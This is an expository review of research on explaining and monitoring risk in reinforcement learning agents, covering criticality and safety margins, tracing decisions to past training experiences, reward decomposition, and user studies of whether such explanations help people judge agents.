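In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) used the gap between the best and worst actions to cut long recordings down to short videos. An agent played 50 games of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Their program kept the five moments with the largest gaps, subject to a minimum distance between them. Each clip covered 40 states, including about ten after the important moment, so viewers saw what led to the choice and what followed.

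Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of players with different amounts of training and asked which player they would like to play on their behalf. When the clips showed moments where the choice of action mattered most, the odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when viewers chose between the best player and the worst. Viewers often called the best player's early moves risky, and seem to have judged that player worse as a result.

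A second version of the program compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so near-identical moments compete with each other and leave room for different ones. In a test with 48 people, this version roughly quadrupled the odds of picking the better of the two weakest players. Viewers often mentioned that the weaker player's video showed a ghost catching it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in a user study.

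People in these experiments ranked players by skill but didn't estimate how often each one would fail, and five clips give them little evidence for that. If a robot falls in one of the five, a viewer might conclude that it falls on a fifth of its trips. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. They also warn that a poorly trained agent may misidentify which moments matter, because the gaps come from its own estimates.

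Missed rewards also produce large gaps. In a simplified Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found high importance in states right next to food, where nobody would expect the player to need guidance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips with the largest gaps as representative of an agent's best performance, and argues for additional measures to convey the agent's limitations. A video of a robot's most important moments could therefore consist mostly of successful deliveries.

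### What random actions would cost

A value gap depends on the agent's estimates, and the gap alone doesn't show whether they are right. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define a quantity that engineers can check in a simulator. *True criticality* is the reward the agent would lose, on average, if random choices replaced its next $n$ actions and it then returned to its usual policy:

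$$c(t,n;\pi) = E_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - E_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma].$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with $n$ random actions starting at step $t$. On the narrow stretch, one random action has an average value of (10 + 7 − 50)/3 = −11, so the criticality is 10 − (−11) = 21. On the park path, the criticality is 7 − 6 = 1. The definition is adapted from one in an earlier study of trust, in which a person had to decide whether a state was critical.

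To estimate criticality, Grushin and colleagues save the game at the chosen moment and let the agent play on, adding up its discounted reward. Then they reload the saved game, make $n$ random moves, hand control back to the agent and add up the reward again. They repeat the random version at least ten times, stopping once the average loss in reward is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true figure. Each run lasts 459 steps, after which a discount of 0.99 per step would reduce any reward to less than 1% of its full amount.

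In these games, the engineers only have to do the normal run once because the same moves always have the same results. If an environment involves chance, they have to repeat that run as well. They must also be able to return to the chosen moment, which is impossible on a real hillside.

Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the one it rates worst. But that action may be harmless, in which case the test would understate how much the choice of action matters. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agent's ratings may not reflect its policy's failings.

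They also rejected the variance of the return under random actions as a measure of criticality. If one of 21 actions earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100, replacing the best action with a random one lowers the return by about 190 on average. If the actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, the average loss is only 100, yet the variance is about twice as large. Measuring the loss against a perfect policy would make criticality independent of the agent, but would require finding that policy first.

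### From a quick score to a safety margin

These simulations take too long to run while an agent is working, so Grushin and colleagues use a *proxy*, a score that the agent's network produces almost instantly. For agents with action values, the proxy is the difference between the highest and lowest action values. For agents with action probabilities, it is the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities.

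They then work out what true criticality a given proxy score usually corresponds to. For each agent, they run 1,000 episodes and select one moment from each. They pick half of these moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of proxy scores, because high scores are rare. At each moment, they record the proxy score and estimate the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

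The researchers smooth the data and then find, for each score, a limit that the loss does not exceed in 95% of moments. They adjust this limit so that it never falls as the score rises. The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which the limit, along with the limit for every smaller number tested, stays within the user's tolerance. They store the results in a table so that an operator's screen can look them up instantly.

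Suppose the table shows that, when a robot's value gap is 12, the limit on lost reward is 4 points after one random action, 9 after two and 25 after four. An operator who will tolerate a loss of 10 points gets a margin of two random actions. The true margin might be three, but nobody tested three random actions.

The margins can be useful even if the proxy is crude. If many moments with low scores turn out to be critical, the limit for low scores goes up and the margins get shorter. The margins then understate the robot's safety, which is better than overstating it.

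But the tolerance applies to the *expected* loss, so it has the same weakness as a limit on expected cost. A random action with a 5% chance of losing 60 points has an expected loss of 3, well within a tolerance of 10.

### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. Pong is a simple table-tennis game, and Beamrider is a shooting game in which enemies can destroy the player's ship. For each game, they trained one agent with APE-X, an algorithm that learns action values, and another with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, and the Beamrider agents were of intermediate skill. Collecting the data for all four agents took about a week on one desktop computer.

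The paper tested the limits by recalculating them from part of the data and trying them on 200 other moments per agent. The estimated loss stayed within the limit in 93% to 100% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The limit for any particular score is less certain because few sampled moments share that score. By the paper's rough calculation, the percentage could fall short by 8 to 10 points. The table also leaves out the highest 5% of sampled scores, where data were sparse, so an operator's screen would need a separate rule for some of the most urgent moments.

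In Pong, the A3C network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. Random moves could leave the APE-X agent "confused" after it regained control, so that it lost a second point, and 16 random moves sometimes did more harm than 32. When more random moves don't always do more harm, the researchers recommend testing every number of moves instead of only a few.

In Beamrider, they compared the margins shortly before the ship was destroyed with the average over whole episodes. The table below uses a tolerance of 1 point of discounted reward.

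| Agent | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before | Average over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margin was already well below average four steps before the end. The APE-X agent's margin was still almost normal at that point and dropped only in the last two steps. A few steps of an arcade game last a fraction of a second, too little time for a person to react.

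### Would watching 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

For the A3C agent, 47% of the ship's destructions came at moments with the lowest 5% of safety margins. That share would have been about 5% if safety margins were unrelated to danger, so they clearly help identify dangerous moments. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. The share was only 22% for the APE-X agent, and the researchers didn't run this test on Pong because the agents there rarely lost points.

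The test was whether the proxy score just before each destruction was among the top 5% of all scores. Nobody intervened. Just before its destruction, the ship may already have been beyond saving. Even if it wasn't, a supervisor would have needed to know a better move and make it immediately.

A supervisor would also see many alarms for every loss. In an episode of 2,000 steps, alarms on 5% of steps would mean 100 alarms, some of them in clusters, and only one step can be the last before the ship is lost. If people turned to other work whenever the margin was long, as the paper proposes, they would be looking away for 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's.

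The evidence is better for reviewing recordings after an accident than for live supervision. A developer who starts with the lowest 5% of margins has a fair chance of finding the fatal moment quickly and doesn't have to react in time to prevent it. For live supervision, the method would need to be tested with human operators and a hazard that develops slowly enough for them to act. Grushin and colleagues list a user study as future work.

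The alarm's success is also slightly odd, because the agent often caused the ship's destruction itself. If the agent is about to steer into an enemy, random moves can hardly do worse and may do better, so true criticality is low. But the proxy is often high, because the agent has learned that its choice matters in similar situations. By the paper's definition, such a warning could count as a false alarm even though the ship is about to be destroyed. The researchers consider this confusing enough to suggest looking for another definition.

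### High stakes are not high risk

The difference is easiest to see in three places on the hillside. On the firm path, the ground never gives way and the robot always goes on. Whatever it does, it has a 5% chance of falling on the loose ledge and is certain to fall in the dead end.

| Place | Going on | Stopping | Turning | Value gap | Criticality, one random action | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
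| Firm narrow path | 10 | 10 | −50 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Loose ledge | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Dead end | −50 | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the dead end, random actions can't make things worse. The value gap is 0, criticality is 0 for any number of random actions, and the true safety margin has no upper limit. Torrey and Taylor's teacher is right to save its advice there, since none would help. But an operator who mistook the long margin for safety would stop watching just when someone should warn people on the footpath. A HIGHLIGHTS video wouldn't be centered on this moment, though it could show the fall if an important choice came a few steps earlier.

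The firm path has the largest gap and no danger, as long as the robot keeps choosing well. If it turned by mistake on one step in 1,000, each step would carry a 0.1% risk of a fall, but the gap between its options would still be 60. The gap measures how bad a mistake would be, but the operator also needs to know how often the robot makes one. To address this, Torrey and Taylor had the learner announce its next move, so that the teacher could give advice only when the state was important and the move was wrong. A robot that announced its moves would still need a supervisor, human or otherwise, who knew which moves were better.

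When a robot is heading into a dead end, its choice of action matters a lot at the last point where it can turn back, and not at all after that. The choice also matters less once the robot reaches safety. A screen that showed only the safety margin would look the same whether the robot was trapped or safe, so it should also show the probability of failure.

### Random moves and real mistakes

Random actions are a convenient way to model errors because they don't require predicting what will go wrong. But they can cancel each other out, unlike a steady fault. Suppose a robot can only move left or right, and there is an edge five steps to its right. Sixteen random moves take it over the edge in about 21% of runs, since moves to the left undo most moves to the right. A steering fault that always pulls right takes it over in five moves. A safety margin estimated from random moves could therefore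 be far too long for a robot with a bent wheel or a shifted map.

With four possible actions, a quarter of random moves will also match the agent's choice by chance. In other machines, random actions may be much worse than any likely error. A car that jerked its wheel at random on a motorway would have a very short margin, even if its real mistakes were braking slightly late. The margin is most useful for comparing moments in the same task, because the gap between random and real errors may then be roughly constant, though nobody has shown that it is.

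A margin is still more practical than a raw score, because an operator can't interpret a difference of 5 between log probabilities. If the robot acts twice a second, a margin of four actions means it can behave randomly for about two seconds before the expected loss may pass the limit. The operator can compare that with the time it takes to reach the stop button. The operator also has to know the limit, since a longer margin may only mean that someone chose a higher limit.

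Even then, the operator can't tell from the margin what the hazard is. A margin of two wrong moves could mean that the robot is about to slide on gravel, hit a walker or miss a bonus for early delivery. The operator would know how quickly to act, but not whether to stop the robot, clear the footpath or do nothing.

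## Which past experiences taught the agent to avoid an action?

A developer who reviews the robot's trips may notice that it always turns away from one stretch of path and want to know why. The robot may have fallen there early in training, or an engineer may have set a penalty too high. Failure probabilities and safety margins can't identify the cause, because they describe what may happen next. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, used the training log to ask whether an agent's "bad experiences", the training steps on which something went wrong, explain its current choices.

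### Replaying the training log

Their agent is *tabular*, which means that it keeps a table with one value for each action in each state it can tell apart. Every training step changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the step size, which shrinks as an entry is updated more times. If the step ends the episode, the update omits the term with $\gamma$ because no further reward can follow.

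Since the updates are only arithmetic, anyone with the starting table and a complete log can rebuild the trained table exactly. Irfan and colleagues rerun the log under three conditions. FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained agent. SKIP omits the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes the penalty from the reward.

Suppose the values in the delivery robot's table are 8 for the ledge and 7.5 for the park, and the step size is 0.1. The robot then falls from the ledge, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip.

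| Condition | New value of the ledge | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 8 + 0.1 × (−50 − 8) = 2.2 | Park |
| NEUTRALIZE | 8 + 0.1 × (0 − 8) = 7.2 | Park |
| SKIP | 8 | Ledge |

The penalty accounts for most of the drop, but the robot would have switched to the park even without it, because a trip that ends on the ledge earns no further reward. Unlike SKIP, NEUTRALIZE preserves what the robot learned from the trip ending there.

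Two small test problems show how SKIP and NEUTRALIZE differ. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole ends the game with a reward of 0, so there is no penalty to remove and NEUTRALIZE is identical to FULL. SKIP changed the agent's choice in one state, and the agent's success rate was 7.5% instead of 11%. In a cliff-walking task, a fall sends the agent back to the start. Under SKIP, the value of stepping off the cliff stayed at its initial 0, compared with −109.17 for the trained agent. The agent kept walking off until time ran out. Under NEUTRALIZE, the agent still moved away from the edge.

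### The road departure in episode 435

The main tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent chooses a combination of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds and earns reward for each metre of progress. Leaving the road incurs a 100-point penalty and ends the episode.

Irfan and colleagues ask why a trained car brakes and steers left in one state instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, the car accelerated straight ahead in the same state and went off the road. This one experience lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53.

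| Condition for episode 435's road departure | Lead of braking left over driving straight |
|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Omitted | −1.49 |

Without the experience, the car would drive straight on. Keeping the experience but removing its penalty shifts the balance 1.97 points towards braking, because of the small reward for that step and the end of the episode. The penalty adds another 5.66 points, about three quarters of the total effect. If a developer removed only the penalty, the car would still brake, but only just.

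Together, episode 435 and the rest of the training taught the car to brake. With the experience from that episode omitted, the values of the two actions are around 40 and differ by only 1.49. The rest of the training had brought them so close that one accident was enough to decide between them.

### What happens without any bad experiences

The full task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The car learned it in six stages, each starting with the table from the previous stage. Each replay changed only the current stage, and for the full task it changed only the last 1,200 episodes. Irfan and colleagues then counted how often each version reached the goal from 40 new starting positions.

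| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In two stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the experiences altogether. Most bad experiences were minor, such as touching the edge of the lane, which carries a 1-point penalty and doesn't end the episode. A car that cuts a corner touches the edge but also makes progress, so without the penalty the step looks like a success in the log, and the car can learn to prefer it. If the replay omits the step, the car learns nothing from it.

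The drop from 33 to 0 may be due to the number of updates discarded rather than the content of the bad experiences. SKIP discards 22% of the updates, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try discarding as many ordinary ones. Losing 32% of the updates did no harm in the parked-vehicle stage, which is some evidence that the number alone wasn't responsible. But many choices in the full task were nearly ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the best two actions, so almost any large edit might have changed some of them. Each stage was also trained only once.

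### Forty-seven decisions before a failure

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at starting points from which the trained car succeeded but an altered car failed. In each case, they reviewed the altered car's last ten decisions and picked the latest one where the trained car would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal (or neutralization, if the failing car came from NEUTRALIZE) would change the trained car's choice.

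They found such a group every time, and in 46 cases the trained car switched to the failing car's action. The switches are not very surprising, because removing all of a stage's bad experiences from the trained car produces SKIP, which by definition takes the failing action. The small number of experiences the search needed is more informative. For 25 decisions, one was enough.

In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were times when the agent had tried the same action in the same state and it had gone wrong. In 15 others, things had gone wrong in the state that the action leads to. An explanation based only on accidents in the present state would have left out those 15.

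Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice, but this is a weak control because most entries in a table have little effect on each other. A better control removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, which changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had any such experiences. A list of accidents can therefore leave out part of the reason for avoiding an action, such as a series of uneventful attempts that earned little.

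Irfan and colleagues also tested whether the explained decisions affected the outcome of the drive. They let a failing car drive up to the explained decision, then handed control to the trained car. The trained car reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. With the explaining experiences removed from its log, it failed all nine runs in the same way as the original failing car. In the other six runs, the handover came less than a second before the car left the road, too late for any version to recover.

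Three rescues is a small number, and the decisions were unusual. In the 140 cases behind them, the trained car reached the explained state on its own run only 38 times. Most of these explanations therefore concern what the car would do in a difficult situation it normally avoids.

### Leaving out whole groups of trips

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) trace an agent's decisions to its training data. They sort recorded runs into clusters of similar behaviour and, for each cluster, train a new agent on the data without it. They attribute a decision to the cluster whose removal changes the decision most. If several clusters tie, they pick the one whose removal alters the data least.

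In a grid world with lava, 60 runs formed ten clusters, including one for "falling into the lava". Decisions were attributed to only three clusters, and the paper reports that the influential ones concerned reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some decisions depended on runs that had never passed through the square where the agent made the decision.

Testing groups of experiences is more useful than testing single ones when an agent has learned the same lesson many times. If a robot has fallen 20 times at one bend, omitting any single fall may change nothing, even though the falls together taught it to avoid the bend. D'BEAST therefore tests groups as well as single experiences. But a cluster of whole runs also contains everything else that happened in those runs, and leaving the cluster out can't separate an accident from its penalty. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement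 Learning* (2025) attributes decisions to smaller units, the behaviours found within runs.

Retraining an agent without some of its past runs makes it hard to tell what those runs taught it, a problem that exact replay avoids. In Seaquest, a submarine game, leaving out any one of the eight clusters of runs changed the agent's action about 90–94% of the time. When actions change this often whichever cluster is missing, a change in one decision is weak evidence that the missing runs had taught it. Retraining on the complete data with different random numbers would show how much of the change is noise. A replication by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found only partial support for the original claims.

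### How much the penalties weigh

A related paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019), splits the reward into types, such as progress and crashes, and has the agent learn a separate value for each. The agent chooses the action with the highest total, so these values are part of how it decides, unlike those of a risk critic trained afterwards.

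Suppose a delivery earns the robot 12 points, minus 2 for time if it takes the ledge or 5 if it goes through the park. If the robot falls, it loses 50 points and earns none. In frost, it falls on 10% of ledge crossings.

| Reward type | Ledge | Park | Park's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10.8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Time | −1.8 | −5 | −3.2 |
| Falls | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 3 |

A full list like this is tiring to read when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. This is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, along with the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. Here, the 5 points for avoiding falls outweigh the 3.2 lost to time, so the explanation is that the park is slower but avoids falls.

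The separate values are correct only if they are all calculated for the same future behaviour. An earlier method calculated each type of reward's value as if the agent would act to maximise that reward alone. In a grid world, its value for "gold" included gold that the agent would never collect, and the agent kept walking into a wall beside the treasure. On the hillside, a "falls" value learned this way would reflect the smallest achievable risk, not the risk from the way this robot drives. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every value using the action with the best total, and prove that the values become correct when they are stored in a table. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used the earlier method and checked in a driving task that its agent learned about as well as one with a single undivided value, but good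 driving doesn't show that the separate values are accurate.

Reward decomposition can show that an agent avoids an accident for reasons other than the penalty for it. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the crash penalty hardly affected decisions near the landing pad. Those decisions depended mostly on extra rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which engineers had added to help the agent learn. Searching through past crashes would probably explain little about such an agent.

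The table would show the same 5 points for falls whether the robot had learned them from one fall or from 200. Neutralizing a single logged event shows how much that event's penalty contributed, such as the 5.66 points from episode 435.

### Agents too large for a table

Exact replay works for D'BEAST because each update changes only one entry. In a neural network, each update can change the value of every action in every state. Retraining the network without each experience in turn is rarely practical. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* that this would take about 462 days for a simulated humanoid.

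Their own method took about one day. Each experience trains only a random half of the network, and the other half stands in for an agent that never had that experience. To check the estimates, they tested whether omitting an experience made the network worse at predicting it. It did in over 90% of cases, but this doesn't show that the method can find the accident that led to a particular decision.

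*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the direction in which each experience changed the network with the direction that would make a given action more likely. The paper applies this method to a simulated car that learned to slow down behind other vehicles. At first, the most influential experiences were any in which slowing had worked well or another action had not, regardless of traffic. Later, most came from similar situations, with the car close behind another vehicle. The method covers only one round of data collection and training at a time, so it can't trace a habit back to an accident many rounds earlier.

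Even an estimate targeted at one behavior may pick up something else. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a language model during reinforcement learning, so the cause was known. Ranking training steps by the size of their effect on the model, without reference to the habit, found the right steps over four times as often as chance. This ranking matched or beat the best purpose-built method in two of three training runs. Attempts to identify individual responses within a step gave inconsistent results across runs.

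Even for a small table, replaying a fixed log can't fully show what would have happened if an experience had never occurred. If the car had stayed on the road in episode 435, it might have tried driving straight again in episode 436, left the road then, and learned the same lesson from that accident. The replay can't include that accident because it isn't in the log.

Some evidence suggests that this gap can be small. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates an experience's direct effect on the agent from its effect on the data the agent collects later. In tests on two simulated walking robots, including the second effect barely improved predictions. However, those tests covered two consecutive rounds of training, and the agent's experience can diverge far more over hundreds of episodes.

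### Old accidents and present dangers

A robot may refuse to go onto a ledge because it once fell there, even if workers have since put up a railing. If it never returns, it can't discover the repair, so it will keep its low value estimate for the ledge after the hazard is gone. Tracing the refusal to the old fall therefore doesn't show that the ledge is still dangerous.

The accident may also have happened somewhere other than the present junction. Only seven coarse features represent the simulated car's surroundings, and Irfan and colleagues warn that physically different situations can share one entry in the table, so the "same state" in episode 435 may have been a tighter bend. A developer who has the episode number can look up where the car was, which is perhaps the most practical benefit of tracing a decision to a particular event. Someone still has to test driving straight at the present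 junction to find out whether it is dangerous there.

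## Do these explanations match the agent, and do they help people?

If a robot refuses to approach a ledge because of an earlier fall, an explanation that cites the fall can be correct about the robot and still mislead people about how dangerous the ledge is. An explanation of risk therefore has to pass three tests. It should be faithful to the agent, any risk it states should match how often harm actually occurs, and people who read it should judge the risk better than people who don't.

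An explanation can match the agent without helping people. If a robot's estimated risk of falling is 0.5% per crossing but it actually falls on 5% of crossings, an explanation that accurately reports the estimate may lead operators to underestimate the danger.

### How well does the xSRL graph match its agent?

Most methods for explaining risk have no user study. xSRL, which adds estimates of reward and risk to a graph of the agent's policy, has both fidelity tests and a study of 270 people. To test fidelity, Shefin and colleagues ran several agents for about 2,000 steps each in a simulated navigation task, where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They compared the outcomes with the graph's predictions and averaged the results over five graphs per agent.

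The SAC agent had no safety mechanism. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each added a separate safety policy, while SQRL learned the task and the safety constraint together.

| Agent | Error in risk | Error in reward | Task or safety policy correctly identified | Actions the graph got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44.5% | 30.4% | – | 63.4% |
| AdvExRL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 59.2% | 34.25% |
| RRL-MF | 48.4% | 27.4% | 94.7% | 31.7% |
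| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | – | 32.4% |

The paper's introduction claims an error in risk of less than 33.5%, but that is true only of AdvExRL. The error for SQRL was nearly twice as large.

Each percentage is the typical size of the error divided by a measure of scale, usually the range of the values, so a 33.2% error doesn't mean that a third of the estimates were wrong. If the risk estimates ran from 0 to 0.6, it would mean they were typically off by about 0.2, and an operator couldn't use a graph like that to check a 2% limit.

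The test compares the graph's average for a group of states with the learned estimates for the individual states, so it measures how much detail the grouping loses. It doesn't check those estimates against real failures. If the risk critic halved every risk, the graph would halve them too, and the score would stay the same. To test the critic, someone would have to collect the moments it rates at 0.05 and count how many end in a violation. Ignoring the discount, about 5 in 100 should if the critic is accurate.

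Even the best fidelity score in the table, 94.7%, doesn't show that the graph captures the safety policy's decisions. Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy made most of RRL-MF's decisions. If it made 95 out of 100, a graph that labelled every arrow "task decision" would score 95% but miss the safety policy's five decisions, which are the ones an operator would ask about. Any fidelity score that averages over ordinary moments has this weakness, and it matters more for risk because dangerous moments are rare.

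### What did 270 people learn from it?

Shefin and colleagues divided students and online participants into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one kind of explanation for one of the three agents with a safety mechanism. The three kinds were the reward and risk estimates alone, the plain policy graph, and xSRL, which combines them. The "unsafe" agents in the study had no protection, and the researchers had forced them into harmful actions.

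For each agent, participants said what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also said which of two agents was safer.

| Result | Estimates alone | Policy graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unsafe agents | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| Correct answers, safe agents | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Chose the safer agent, AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
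| Chose the safer agent, RRL-MF | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| Chose the safer agent, SQRL | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |

The paper concludes that xSRL was the most effective and that this confirmed its hypothesis that the combination would beat either part alone. But adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference on unsafe agents, and the gain on safe agents was 3.7 percentage points. Ninety people answered three questions under each kind of explanation, so that gain is 10 answers out of 270, which chance could easily produce. The paper reports no significance tests. The evidence that the graph helps more than risk estimates alone is stronger, because the difference on unsafe agents was 33 answers.

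Overall, people chose the safer agent slightly more often with the plain graph than with xSRL. Out of 90 people, 76 chose correctly with the graph, 73 with xSRL and 63 with the estimates alone. In the weakest group, only 12 of 30 people chose correctly, and most picked the vulnerable agent. But groups of 30 are too small to rank the methods. When 70% of such a group answers correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

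A bigger problem is that, before answering, everyone watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under interference and the protected one succeeded. Someone who remembered the videos could answer the question about success, and probably the one about which agent was safer, without reading any explanation. Shefin and colleagues say that seeing the final outcome directly influenced the choice. The study had no group without an explanation, so nobody can tell how much of the 77.4% came from xSRL.

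The paper also contains two inconsistencies. It gives 40.2% as the accuracy of the plain graph for RRL-MF, but the average of 73.7% requires about 67.8%, so the 40.2% is probably a misprint. The text also says that more than half of participants were highly confident in every case except the estimates alone for AdvExRL, but the paper's figures show more than half in that case and less than half in three others. Neither inconsistency changes the main result, but they are reasons not to rely on the smaller differences.

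### Can people spot what the agent has missed?

The idea of testing whether an explanation leads people to trust the right agent predates xSRL. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people how an agent acts in its *critical states*, where a random action would do much worse than the best one. People can let the agent drive if its choices in these states look sensible, and otherwise they know where to take over.

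Their first study used the table-tennis game Pong and had 72 participants. The researchers made up sets of critical states with at most one flaw each. People trusted the agent clearly less when a set showed it making a wrong move. Their stated trust didn't fall when a set left out a kind of situation that the agent should have recognised as critical, but there was weak evidence that they were somewhat more inclined to take control.

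That second result is worrying for explanations of risk, because a robot that has never learned that frost is dangerous won't list frost among its critical states. An operator has to notice the omission without help.

In the second study, 60 people judged two simulated cars on a motorway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the first handled. People saw ten critical states for each car, ten random states, or a minute of driving. Then they rated how likely they would be to take control in new scenes.

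Only the people who had seen critical states said they would take control significantly more from the worse car. This is good evidence that a well-chosen explanation can help people tell a better car from a worse one, because it measures what people said they would do in particular scenes rather than how much they liked the explanation. On the trust questionnaire, the preference for the better car was not statistically significant.

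Critical states also made people less likely to take control of either car. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, and for the better car it may have been. For the worse car, whether it was a gain depends on the scene, because the car couldn't handle some scenes. Huang and colleagues didn't ask people how often they thought each car would crash, so the study can't show whether people trusted each car the right amount or only trusted the better car more than the worse one.

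### Explanations that reassure people wrongly

An explanation gives false reassurance when it leaves people thinking a risk is lower than it is. The recent user studies rarely measure this directly, but several measure something similar.

In the closest study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to get itself killed. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

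| Explanation | Correct | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video was the only explanation that helped people identify every goal clearly more often than guessing would. Even with the video, people identified the self-destructive agent just 45 times out of about 100, mistaking it for a ghost hunter 28 times and for an agent trying to survive 21 times. With the highlighted picture, people most often said this agent was eating dots. When people read only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to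 believe an agent is doing something sensible, but they say this needs more research.

In one useful exception, people who saw the expected rewards identified the self-destructive agent 50.5% of the time, though they did little better than guessing on the other three agents. This is probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. A display that shows expected harm directly may be better at revealing a dangerous agent than one that shows what the agent is looking at.

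People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They rated the description of the next action in words almost as highly as the video, but their answers after reading it were barely better than guessing. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy but last in the ratings. People who felt "very confident" after reading the next action were right 20.8% of the time.

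The study has limits that its designers mostly admit. Some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, there were only four questions for each kind of explanation, and nobody checked whether participants were still paying attention. The questions were also about goals rather than danger, though an operator who mistakes a self-destructive agent for one that is trying to survive would presumably misjudge its risk as well.

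Other recent experiments also find that liking an explanation and learning from it are different. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which tested explanations of a problem about social security benefits, found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results. People were satisfied even with *placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content. Conversely, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but they showed only a limited preference for it. For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation.

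Smooth behaviour can reassure people too. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. When the robot fumbled the bottle, their confidence in it fell by 3.4 points on average, on a scale from −5 to 5. When it threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, their confidence hardly changed, and 42% thought it had done its job.

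The overall difference between types of failure fell just short of the threshold Violette and colleagues had set in advance. Still, the thermos result suggests that people can miss a failure shown in a summary video if nobody tells them what the robot was meant to do. For example, a delivery robot may look safer when it drives steadily down the wrong path than when it hesitates on the right one.

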